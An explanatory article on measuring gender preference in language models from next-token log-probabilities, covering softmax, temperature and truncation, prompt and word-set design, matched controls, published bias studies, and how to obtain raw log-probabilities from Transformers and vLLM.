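# Measuring gender preference in language models from token log-probabilities, and what temperature changes

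## How a language model assigns probabilities to words and samples from them

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. They write by computing these probabilities, picking a word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Because the program computes the probabilities before it picks a word, a researcher can read them without generating any text. After "The engineer said that", a model gives some probability to "he" and some to "she", and comparing the two measures its gender leaning in that sentence. A setting called temperature, which many users know as a dial for creativity, acts later. It changes how often the program picks each word, but not the model's own probabilities.

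At each step, the model computes logits from the context and converts them to probabilities. Temperature then adjusts these probabilities, truncation removes the least likely tokens, and the sampler draws one of the remaining tokens at random. The measurement uses the probabilities before temperature adjusts them.

### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token: the user's prompt, any instructions the application adds, and whatever the model has already written in its answer.

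The model uses the context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the network condenses the context into a list of numbers, and each token has its own list of the same length, set during training. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. The logit is higher when the token's list aligns more closely with the context's.

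Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The results are all positive and sum to 1.

No step so far is random, so the same model, context and computing conditions produce the same logits each time, although Hydari and Iqbal point out that commercial services can introduce small numerical differences, for instance through the way they batch requests. One pass through the model is therefore enough to read a probability, whereas estimating it by counting words in generated text would take many samples.

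### Log-probabilities and log-odds

Software usually reports a token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less probable tokens have more negative values.

In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 after "The engineer said that". The log-probabilities are -0.51 and -1.61. Subtracting the male value from the female one gives log-odds of -1.10, which is the logarithm of the ratio 0.20/0.60. Zero would mean no preference, and a positive value would mean a preference for "she". The female share of the two pronouns' combined probability is 0.20/0.80, or 25%.

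Log-odds and female share contain the same information, since the share equals 1 / (1 + exp(-log-odds)). The share is easier to read, but log-odds are easier to compare and average because three-to-one odds for "he" and three-to-one odds for "she" are equally far from zero, at -1.10 and +1.10. Both figures leave out the remaining 0.20 of probability, which went to words such as "the" and "they". Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would give the same log-odds, even though the model would then rarely write either pronoun.

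*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows, by taking logarithms of the softmax formula, that a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens in that context. The constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the log-odds of "she" against "he" equal the difference between their logits. This helps when software exposes only logits. If several tokens count as female or male, the probabilities in each group have to be added before taking the logarithm.

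### Temperature, truncation and the draw

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. In the invented example it would write "he" every time, and the 25% female share would not appear in the output. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured this effect by asking a model called clef-flash to guess whether a girl or a boy had written a child's sentence that gave no clue to the writer's gender. The model's mean probability for "girl" rather than "boy" was 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its gendered answers when only the top answer was counted.

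Deployed models usually sample instead, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). Sampling means drawing the next token at random, with each token's chance of being drawn equal to its probability. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below 0.60 yields "he", one between 0.60 and 0.80 yields "she", and anything higher yields some other word. The computer then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process for the next token.

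Temperature, written T, is a number by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax:

P(token i at temperature T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

At T = 1, the formula returns the model's own probabilities. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely token, and higher values spread it more evenly across tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that allows it normally uses greedy or near-greedy decoding instead.

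Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with a vocabulary of four actions for a customer-support system:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | -1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature T widens or narrows the gaps between token probabilities, but it doesn't change the tokens' ranking or the logits. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains in lay terms that temperature affects how a model samples from what it knows, but not the knowledge itself. A measurement of the model should therefore use raw log-probabilities, which are computed from the unmodified logits. Processed log-probabilities are computed after temperature or truncation is applied, so they also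 depend on the sampling settings.

Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which Aboulalaâ puts at 0.9 to 0.95 in practice. Truncation is meant to avoid nonsense. If unsuitable tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text sampled without truncation will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will condition every later token on it.

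Programs usually apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. Aboulalaâ calls this order a convention and says it matters. The algorithm in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) instead cuts the list of candidates before dividing by temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) covers both orders and explains where they differ. Temperature never changes which tokens top-k keeps, because it never changes their ranking. The set of tokens top-p keeps grows as temperature rises, unless the program fixes that set at T = 1 beforehand.

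The order of temperature and truncation can decide whether a gendered word appears at all. Suppose the other words in the invented example are "the" at 0.10, "they" at 0.06 and "it" at 0.04, and top-p has an unusually strict threshold of 0.5. At T = 1, "he" alone passes the threshold, so "she" is dropped. At T = 2, "he" falls to 0.39 and "she" rises to 0.23, so top-p keeps both. "She" can therefore be drawn at T = 2 if temperature is applied first, but can't be drawn at any temperature if truncation is applied first. At the usual thresholds of 0.9 or more, top-p removes a word only when more probable tokens already hold nearly all the probability. The raw log-odds are -1.10 in all of these cases.

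### Two things called gender preference

People use "gender preference" both for the gender a model makes more probable in a text and for the gender it picks when told to choose whom to hire or help. A model may give "he" a probability of 0.60 after "The engineer said that" simply because most engineers in its training text were men. That probability does not show that the model would recommend Paul for an engineering job over an equally qualified Anna.

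A model's expectation here means the probability it assigns to the next word, so a log-probability measures it directly. Training fits these probabilities to a large body of text, so a high probability marks a continuation as typical, and Aboulalaâ warns against reading it as correct. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave four models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and read the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word. They then subtracted the log-odds after a matched control without the gendered detail, such as "Someone was walking down the street". On average the detail moved the log-odds by 0.66 towards the stereotyped gender, which nearly doubles the odds. The prompts don't involve selecting anyone, so the result concerns only the model's expectation of who will be mentioned next.

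All four were base models, which developers train only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained further to answer requests. Chen and colleagues left them out because these models give "She" and "He" negligible probability at that point. The two kinds can behave very differently. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) told models to output only a number, which one tuned model always did and one base model almost never did.

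Further training can shift the expected gender too. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of further training and 3.14 times the base model's after the last. Some of this increase over the base model may come from the prompts, because the base model received an opening to continue while the tuned versions received an instruction.

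To measure a model's choice, a researcher has to present the choice in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Havinga did this with six decision models, which return a probability for each option so that other software can act on it. The prompts described decisions such as whether a person should get a loan, a transplant or a visa, and within each decision only the person's stated gender, age or race changed. Five of the six models gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The difference was small, at 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, or at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Pronoun probabilities could not have shown this difference in how the models treat applicants.

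In practice, a model's expectations about gender can differ from how it treats women and men. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten chat models on both, using sampled answers rather than log-probabilities. One task was to imagine who had written a child's sentence about, for example, a doll or an action figure. The other was to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In the writing task, GPT-5.5 leaned towards neither gender. It rarely departed from the stereotype, and did so about equally often for feminine and masculine sentences. But it rated abusing a woman at 1.04 and abusing a man at 6.10. DeepSeek V4-Flash showed the reverse pattern. It assigned feminine sentences to boys far more readily than masculine sentences to girls, but rated every act 7 whether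 the victim was a woman or a man. Because 7 is the highest possible rating, those scores could hide a difference in treatment, so the GPT-5.5 result is stronger evidence that expectations and treatment can differ.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar result for social class. Seven of eight models associated elite Chilean surnames with high status more strongly than common ones, but the surnames barely changed their decisions about matched candidates. The strength of the association did not reliably predict the size of the effect on decisions (a correlation of 0.20), though eight models are too few to estimate this relationship precisely.

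Studies of models' choices also disagree with each other. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job adverts to ask several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview, and most models tended to favour men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of the 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, and suggests that the framing of the task may determine which gender a model favours.

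The gender preference measured in a model depends on what the prompt asks, even when the candidates are the same. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%, but the job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men. Part of the salary gap came from the adjectives attached to each version, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, rather than from the name and pronouns. Measuring preference in interview decisions therefore requires putting that decision in the prompt and reading the probabilities of its answers, because a salary question or a pronoun's probability would measure something else.

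## Choosing the prompt, the words and the score

After deciding whether to measure a model's expectation or its choice, a researcher still has to select the form of the prompt, the words that count as female and male, and the score that combines their probabilities. Any of these decisions can change the size of the result, and some can reverse its direction.

Take an invented model that reads "The person at the flower shop was a" and gives the next word these probabilities:

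| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| man | 0.30 |
| boy | 0.02 |
| woman | 0.22 |
| girl | 0.16 |
| all other words | 0.30 |

"Man" is the most probable word, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.22 for "woman", so a researcher who counts only these two words would report a male leaning. Also counting "boy" and "girl" would change that to a female leaning, because the two female words total 0.38 and the two male words total 0.32.

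### Sentences to complete

The simplest probe is an unfinished sentence that ends just before the gendered word. The researcher reads the next-token probabilities to measure which gender the model makes more likely to come next. This form suits base models because the prompt looks like ordinary text.

The rest of the sentence can distort the result because it has gender associations of its own. In early trials, Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, found that models often associated the active voice, as in "he/she/they gave me suggestions", with men. This could override or amplify the effect of the job. Their benchmark, OccuGender, therefore puts each of 40 jobs into the same 50 prompts and averages the results. If each job had its own sentence, a difference between the results could come from the jobs or from the sentences.

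The position of the gendered word also matters, because a next-token model computes each word's probability from only the words before it. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) read pronoun probabilities from six open models in a single pass that uses no sampling settings. In one of their datasets the pronoun comes last, as in "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him", so its probability depends on the whole sentence. In another it comes in the middle, as in "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", so the last three words cannot affect it. Five of the six models agreed less with human judgements of gender bias on the second dataset, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

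The word "her" corresponds to two male words, "him" and "his". After "The surgeon called the nurse and instructed", for example, it could begin "her to prepare" or "her assistant to prepare". Comparing "her" with "him" alone therefore inflates the female side, because the probability of "her" includes cases where the male word would be "his". Ending the prompt where only "she" or "he" fits avoids the problem.

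### Questions with fixed answers

A researcher can also ask a question that leaves only a few sensible answers, such as "What is the firefighter's gender? Answer with one word." This form suits instruction-tuned models and is the natural way to measure a choice between candidate answers. But it asks about gender directly, so the answer may differ from what the model would write otherwise.

OccuGender shows how large that difference can be. Half of its prompts are direct questions about a worker's gender, and half are anecdotes about a worker for the model to continue. For jobs that women mostly hold in the United States, the base model Mistral 7B put 83.3% of the probability of all gender answers on female ones with the direct questions and 64.5% with the anecdotes. For jobs that men mostly hold, Llama 2 7B had the higher figure with the anecdotes, putting 89.6% on male answers compared with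 73.5% with the direct questions. Results from the two forms shouldn't be ranked together, because neither is consistently more sensitive.

When the prompt lists the possible answers, their order can matter more than their content. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on problems such as drawing a marble from a bag of red and blue ones. GPT-4o mini often picked the colour listed first, whatever the number of marbles, and Llama 3.1 8B the one listed second.

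Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *When Voice Matters*, found a similar effect in a gender test. They played 732 short recordings, in male and female synthetic voices, to Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts speech. The model had to choose a continuation from options A, B and C. One fitted a gender stereotype, one went against it and one was irrelevant. Qwen2-Audio avoided option A whatever it contained, and the effect persisted when the researchers relabelled the options 1, 2 and 3 and at temperatures from 0.01 to 1. The effect was strong enough to hide any preference between the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped answer. Adding a worked example to the prompt changed the pattern but didn't remove it. A smaller test with two options and 60 recordings showed no comparably strong effect.

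The usual way to correct for the order of the options is to present them in every order and average the log-odds. Suppose a model's log-odds for Anna over Paul are 0.90 when the prompt lists Anna first and -0.50 when it lists Paul first. The average, 0.20, estimates the preference for Anna, and half the difference, 0.70, estimates the advantage of being listed first. Both estimates assume that first place helps the two candidates equally. If it added 0.90 for Anna and 0.50 for Paul, a model with no other preference between them would give the same two figures. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind, with a stronger position effect for female voices than for male ones. They also warn that shuffling the options a few times may not remove the effect.

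Forced choices can also exaggerate a preference, because a trivial difference in the prompt can produce a probability close to 1. Lovering and colleagues found that, for a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability was just over 50%.

Changing the answer format can change which model appears most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models 360 gender questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. They asked each question as multiple choice, as a statement to rate for agreement, and as an open question, and sampled ten answers in each format. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers. In open answers, the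 models more often declined to pick either person, which lowered the measured bias. When the scenario was ambiguous, many of the agreement ratings were extreme, but strong agreement with stereotypes and strong agreement with their opposites cancelled out, so the mean was near zero. In multiple choice, reordering the options sometimes reversed the apparent direction of the bias. All three models are small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may react differently.

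Using several forms together partly protects against this. *SPAGBias* (2026) studies how models associate 62 kinds of space with women or men. It combines sampled answers, log-probabilities of gendered tokens and generated stories. The sampled answers alone took 30 generations for each space, or 1,860 per model.

### Pairs of whole sentences

A third form uses two complete sentences that differ in one gendered word, and compares the probability of each sentence as a whole. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed from the words before it. The words ahead of the gendered word are identical in both sentences and cancel out, which leaves two parts:

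difference = [log P(she | words before) - log P(he | words before)] + [log P(words after | she) - log P(words after | he)]

The first part is the ordinary log-odds of the two pronouns. The second measures how much better the rest of the sentence fits one pronoun than the other, which a next-word probe cannot capture. This second part also depends on the words before the pronoun, which the formula omits for brevity.

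The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose a model gives "She" a probability of 0.02 and "He" 0.03 at the start of a sentence, for log-odds of -0.41. If the words "plans adventurous vacations every year" are 1.8 times as probable after "She", the second part is +0.59 and the total is +0.18. The female version of the whole sentence is then more probable, even though the model would begin more sentences with "He". Whole-sentence scores are therefore suited to comparing the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a text, and less suited to predicting which pronoun it will write.

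AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) describes a study that used this form with 28 models. Belém and colleagues used statistics from the training data to choose sentences whose words have little association with either gender. All 28 models still favoured one version of many sentences. Most gave a much higher probability to the male version of "We appreciate that he's here" and "The flight cancellation affected him", and to the female version of the sentence about vacations.

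Even when the words are neutral, one pronoun may score higher because it is more common. In the flight sentence, the pronoun is the last word, so the score consists almost entirely of the pronoun's own log-odds. But frequency can't fully explain the scores, because the preference was reversed in the vacation sentence.

### Which words to count

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often have separate tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one, and for "She" and "she". After "was a", a model with such a tokenizer would write "woman" with the space attached. A researcher who looks up the version without the space may find a probability near zero and miss the 0.22 in the example. For the same reason, the prompt should end with "a", without a trailing space.

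The safest approach is to add up the probabilities of all the variants. For the word "red", Lovering and colleagues added the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space. Chen, West and Gonen did the same for "female" and "she" and for "male" and "he" in *Guilt by Association*, which tests gendered surroundings. This works as long as each variant is a single token. If a tokenizer cut "Female" into "F" and "emale", counting the token "F" would also include the probability of every other word that starts with that token.

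When a word takes several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. In logarithms, the researcher adds the log-probabilities along the word. OccuGender uses this rule and then sums over all the words in the set:

P(word) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

P(set) = P(word 1) + P(word 2) + …

Suppose a model gives "non" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "binary" 0.50. The log-probabilities are -3.91 and -0.69, which add up to about -4.61, or a probability of 0.01 for "nonbinary". Using only the first token would give 0.02, twice the correct figure, because it would also count words such as "nonsmoker".

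Each word in the female set should also have a counterpart in the male set, such as "man" for "woman" and "boy" for "girl". Paired words can still differ in usage, since English speakers call adult women girls more readily than they call adult men boys. In the flower-shop example, "girl" has eight times the probability of "boy", and including that pair alone changes the log-odds from -0.31 to 0.17. A researcher should choose the sets before seeing the results and publish the probability of every word, so that readers can recompute the score without the disputed words.

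The score should add the probabilities of the words in each set rather than average their log-probabilities. In the example, averaging would give a difference of 0.88 instead of 0.17, because the rare word "boy" would count as much as "man". A difference of 0.88 would suggest a female share of 71%, but when the model writes one of the four words, it would write a female one only 54% of the time.

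Neutral answers need their own set of words. OccuGender counts "they", "them", "nonbinary" and "neutral" as a third category and reports each category's share of the three combined. This category mixes different meanings, since "they" may refer to a nonbinary person, to someone whose gender the text leaves open or, in some prompts, to several people. But leaving it out can hide a large change. In a small trial, Chen, C R and colleagues told Llama 3 8B Instruct to assume that all genders are equally represented in every profession. For jobs held mostly by men, the male share of direct answers fell from 97.8% to 16.4%, while neutral answers rose from 1.7% to 75.9% and female answers reached only 7.7%. A score that compares only female and male words would show a shift towards women but not the much larger shift towards neutral answers.

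The results should also include the chosen words' share of all probability, which Lovering and colleagues call the probability mass. They treat a comparison between words as meaningful when the mass is above about 0.75, and as doubtful when it is as low as 0.30, because the model may then have interpreted the prompt differently. In the marble problems, the base versions of eight open models put only 0.30 to 0.54 on the two colours, while the instruction-tuned versions, which also received task instructions, put 0.54 to 1.00 on them.

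The mass in the flower-shop example is 0.70, and the rest goes to words such as "florist" and "regular". A narrow set of possible answers helps keep the mass high, so OccuGender's prompts name a job and let the model supply a gender. The reverse design names a person's gender and measures whether a stereotype follows. But a model can express one stereotype in many ways, such as "He was a soldier" or "He served in the military". Any list of these would be incomplete, and the score would depend on which phrases the researcher chose.

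### From probabilities to a score

Let F be the summed probability of the female words and M that of the male words. The scores are then:

log-odds = ln(F / M)

female share = F / (F + M)

shift = log-odds after the test prompt - log-odds after the matched control

In the flower-shop example, the matched control is the same prompt without the word "flower":

| Prompt | F | M | Log-odds | Female share |
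|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the flower shop was a | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 54% |
| The person at the shop was a | 0.24 | 0.36 | -0.41 | 40% |

Adding "flower" raises the log-odds of a female word by 0.17 - (-0.41) = 0.58, which multiplies the odds by 1.78. In sampled text, the female share matches the computed 54% only at temperature T = 1.

The log-odds measure the model's leaning after a particular prompt, which is what a reader of its output would notice, while the shift measures the effect of the tested word. If the control had started at -2.00, the same shift of 0.58 would have left the log-odds at -1.42 and the female share at about 19%. The flower shop would still have moved the model towards women, but most of the model's gendered words would have been male. Both figures are needed to show the flower shop's influence and the model's remaining male leaning.

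A shift in log-odds also treats rare and common outcomes more evenly than a difference in percentages does. When the female share rises from 2% to 4%, the odds roughly double and the log-odds rise by 0.71. A rise from 50% to 52% is also two percentage points, but it raises the log-odds by only 0.08.

With many prompts, a researcher can average the log-odds or count how many prompts lean each way. The average measures the size of the leaning, but a few extreme prompts can dominate it, and opposite leanings can cancel out. In the count, a leaning of 51% has the same weight as one of 99%. Reporting both guards against these problems.

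### Why a control is needed

If male words are more common in text than female ones, a model that has learned those frequencies will favour male words after almost any prompt. Favouring a male word after "The engineer was a" would then be weak evidence that the model associates engineers with men. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) found that words for socially advantaged groups occur significantly more often in text than words for disadvantaged ones, and that this makes bias scores based on sentence probabilities less reliable. It proposed alternative scores, which still showed bias, but less than earlier studies had reported.

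Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, had already developed a correction for BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks in a sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the sentence "___ is a programmer" and read the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank.
2. Replace "programmer" with a second blank, giving "___ is a ___", and read the same two probabilities. These are the prior probabilities, which show how likely each pronoun is in such a sentence when the job is unknown.
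3. For each pronoun, divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm.
4. Subtract the result for one pronoun from the result for the other.

The outcome is the log probability bias score. Written out for "she" against "he", it is:

ln[P(she | programmer) / P(she | blank)] - ln[P(he | programmer) / P(he | blank)]

Rearranging the terms gives the log-odds of "she" against "he" with "programmer" in the sentence, minus the same log-odds in a control sentence with a blank in place of "programmer". The score therefore measures how much "programmer" shifts the log-odds.

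Kurita and colleagues tested the score on five associations known from psychological research, such as men with careers and women with family. It detected all five in BERT, while an older method that compared the model's internal representations of words detected none. In a separate task, BERT more often failed to connect a female pronoun to a person in the text when the score associated the topic with men. This correlation was weak (0.21) but statistically significant.

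Their results also suggest that the blank may be a flawed control. BERT associated 80.0% of positive character traits with "he" more strongly than with "she", but also 78.9% of negative ones, so some of the shift towards men may come from filling the blank with any word at all. An ordinary neutral word in the same position would be a fairer comparison.

Next-token models need such a word anyway, because they have no blank to fill. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), which measured associations between objects and rooms, adapted Kurita and colleagues' score to these models by replacing the blank with a neutral equivalent. A matched control serves the same purpose.

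The control should differ from the test prompt only in the element under test. "The person at the shop was a" isolates the effect of "flower". "The person was a" would also remove the shop, so the shift would combine the effects of flowers and shopping.

### The GPT-3 gender test

Brown, Mann and colleagues used log-odds to test GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They ran the prompt "The {occupation} was a", for example "The detective was a", for 388 occupations and compared the probability that a male word came next with the probability that a female word did. The paper gives "man" and "male", and "woman" and "female", as examples of these words but doesn't list them all, so nobody can repeat the calculation exactly.

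GPT-3 gave the male words a higher probability for 83% of the occupations. Those that leaned most strongly male included jobs that require a lot of education, such as legislator, banker and professor emeritus, and jobs that require physical labour, such as mason and sheriff. Midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female. The mean log-odds were -1.11, or odds of about three to one for a male word.

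The researchers then added an adjective to the prompt:

| Prompt | Mean log-odds | Approximate odds, male to female |
|---|---|---|
| The {occupation} was a | -1.11 | 3.0 to 1 |
| The competent {occupation} was a | -2.14 | 8.5 to 1 |
| The incompetent {occupation} was a | -1.15 | 3.2 to 1 |

The figure of -1.11 has no control. It combines the influence of the occupations with any general tendency to write "man" rather than "woman" after "was a", and the test cannot separate the two. The comparison between the rows is stronger evidence, because the prompt without an adjective serves as a matched control. A general preference for male words would affect all three rows and cancel out when they are compared. Adding "competent" shifted the log-odds by -1.03, which nearly triples the odds of a male word, while "incompetent" shifted them by only -0.04.

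A second test of the same model used another prompt form and gave less uniform results. The researchers gave GPT-3 sentences about two people, one of them identified by occupation, and asked which person a pronoun referred to. When the right answer was the person identified by occupation, GPT-3 was correct for 81.7% of female pronouns and 76.7% of male ones. It was the only model in the paper that did better on the female pronouns, although smaller versions had the same kind of training. A model can therefore favor men for most occupations and still link "she" to a worker when the sentence requires it.

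Two years later, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) repeated the occupation test on a model three times the size of GPT-3. It used 323 occupations and named all four of its words: "male", "man", "female" and "woman". The model leaned male for 78% of the occupations, with mean log-odds of -0.77. These figures look milder than GPT-3's, but the paper warns against a direct comparison because the occupations and the prompt template differed. The lack of a control is another reason for caution, since the two models may differ in how often they write "man" after any prompt of this kind.

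### A test with matched controls

Chen, West and Gonen compared gendered details that are only nearby, such as a shop that someone walks past, with ones that involve the person directly. They collected 124 stereotypically gendered concepts from six areas: shops, occupations, activities, sports, academic fields and life priorities. The female concepts included cosmetics stores, ballet and nursing, and the male ones included hardware stores, boxing and physics. An independent measure of word associations matched the label of every concept. They also added 21 neutral concepts, such as coffee shops and swimming.

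Each concept appeared in two conditions. In the direct condition, the person engages with it, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", and the control is "Someone shopped at some store". In the indirect condition, the person only comes across it, and the control for shops is "Someone was walking down the street". Each condition had four wordings, for a total of 1,160 prompts.

For each of the four base models, the researchers computed the shift relative to the control, then reversed the sign for male concepts so that a positive value always meant a shift towards the stereotype.

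The mean shift in log-odds was 0.81 in the direct condition, which multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and 0.66 in the indirect one. Saying that someone walked past a shop (indirect) therefore had 81% of the effect of saying that they shopped there (direct). Averaged over the models, 111 of the 124 concepts shifted the log-odds towards the stereotype in the direct condition and 119 in the indirect one, so the result did not depend on a few extreme cases.

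Before the change of sign, a positive value means a shift towards female words. The separate figures for female and male concepts then look very uneven:

| Model | Direct, female concepts | Direct, male concepts | Indirect, female concepts | Indirect, male concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | -0.57 | 0.94 | -0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.27 | -0.24 | 0.88 | -0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | -0.47 | 1.02 | -0.55 |
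| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | -0.22 | 0.81 | -0.08 |

Female concepts appear to have a much stronger effect than male ones partly because of the controls. The neutral concepts should have produced no shift, but in the indirect condition they moved every model slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23. In the direct condition, the shift ranged from -0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.48 for Llama 3.2 3B. "Someone was walking down the street" and "Someone walked past a coffee shop" differ in more than the concept, and the other differences also affect the log-odds.

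Subtracting the neutral concepts' shift gives a rough correction. For Llama 3.2 3B in the direct condition, the female figure falls from 1.27 to 0.79 and the male figure from -0.24 to -0.72, which makes the two effects nearly equal in size. For Qwen 2.5 7B the correction changes little, and female concepts still have the stronger effect. The overall means of 0.81 and 0.66 are more reliable than the separate figures, because an error that pushes every prompt towards female words raises the result for female concepts and lowers it for male ones, so it largely cancels in the average.

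The researchers also tested generated text from nine models, including instruction-tuned ones and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They followed each sentence with either "The gender of the person is likely" or a question about the person's gender, and sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. A program sorted the answers by keywords such as "woman" and "he". In a check of 18,240 answers, the program had missed the gender in 57.

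Female concepts in the indirect condition raised the proportion of female answers from 14.2% after the control to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect condition had 73% of the effect of the direct one, close to the 81% in the log-odds. The 81% comes from log-odds measured after the bare sentence, while the 73% comes from a different set of models and from answers generated after an explicit request for a gender. The similar results suggest that the influence of the surroundings isn't limited to one form of prompt, at least for short English sentences with a single gendered cue.

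## Getting log-probabilities that temperature has not altered

A gender score needs raw log-probabilities, unaffected by temperature and truncation. Programs often label both raw and processed values "logprobs", so a researcher has to find out which kind a program returns. In the invented example with "he" at 0.60 and "she" at 0.20, using processed values from a temperature of 0.7 would change the same model's log-odds from -1.10 to -1.57 and its female share from 25% to 17%.

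### One pass through an open-weight model

The surest way to get raw values is to run an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers set in training. A single run on the prompt, known as a forward pass, produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. With Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face, the steps are:

1. Convert the prompt into tokens with the model's own tokenizer. For an instruction-tuned model, include the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer.
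2. Call the model directly on these tokens, without the library's text-generation function. The output has one row of logits for each token in the prompt.
3. Take the last row, which holds the logits for the next token.
4. Apply softmax and take the logarithm, without dividing by a temperature first.
5. Look up the tokens in the female and male word sets and add up the probabilities in each set.

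Jackmin801's developer forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs* contains a script that calls a model directly. A direct call returns logits that temperature has not altered, so the script divides them by 0.7 to imitate that temperature.

Each row predicts the token after its own position, so scoring a whole sentence means reading the probability of "she" from the row for the token before it. One pass over a sentence gives all its rows, so comparing two sentences takes two passes.

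Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before step 4 prevents further rounding, though it can't restore precision already lost.

### What serving programs return

Researchers often run open-weight models through a serving program, which handles many requests at once. vLLM is one such program, and its current engine, V1, returns raw log-probabilities unless the user changes a setting called --logprobs-mode. The setting has four values:

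| Mode | What the program returns | Includes temperature and truncation? |
|---|---|---|
| raw_logprobs (default) | log-probabilities | no |
| processed_logprobs | log-probabilities | yes |
| raw_logits | logits | no |
| processed_logits | logits | yes |

The raw logits of the chosen words are enough to calculate log-odds and female shares, but calculating those words' share of the total probability requires the program to return logits for the whole vocabulary.

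Processed values also include other adjustments, such as penalties for repetition and bans on particular words. A repetition penalty could lower the value for "he" just because the prompt already contains "he". If top-p truncation removes "she", its processed probability is zero and its log-probability is minus infinity, even if the model gave "she" a probability of 20%.

The raw default is a change from V0, vLLM's previous engine. In Jackmin801's comparison, vLLM's values closely matched those from Transformers after the script divided the Transformers logits by 0.7, so vLLM's values must have included temperature at the time. A study that used such a version at a temperature other than 1 may have reported processed values, and repeating it in V1 would give different figures for the same model. Researchers should report the vLLM version, the log-probability mode and all sampling settings.

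In most programs, processed and raw values are the same at T = 1 with truncation, penalties and word bans switched off. Researchers who have only processed values can still calculate the raw log-odds if they know the temperature and all other adjustments were off.

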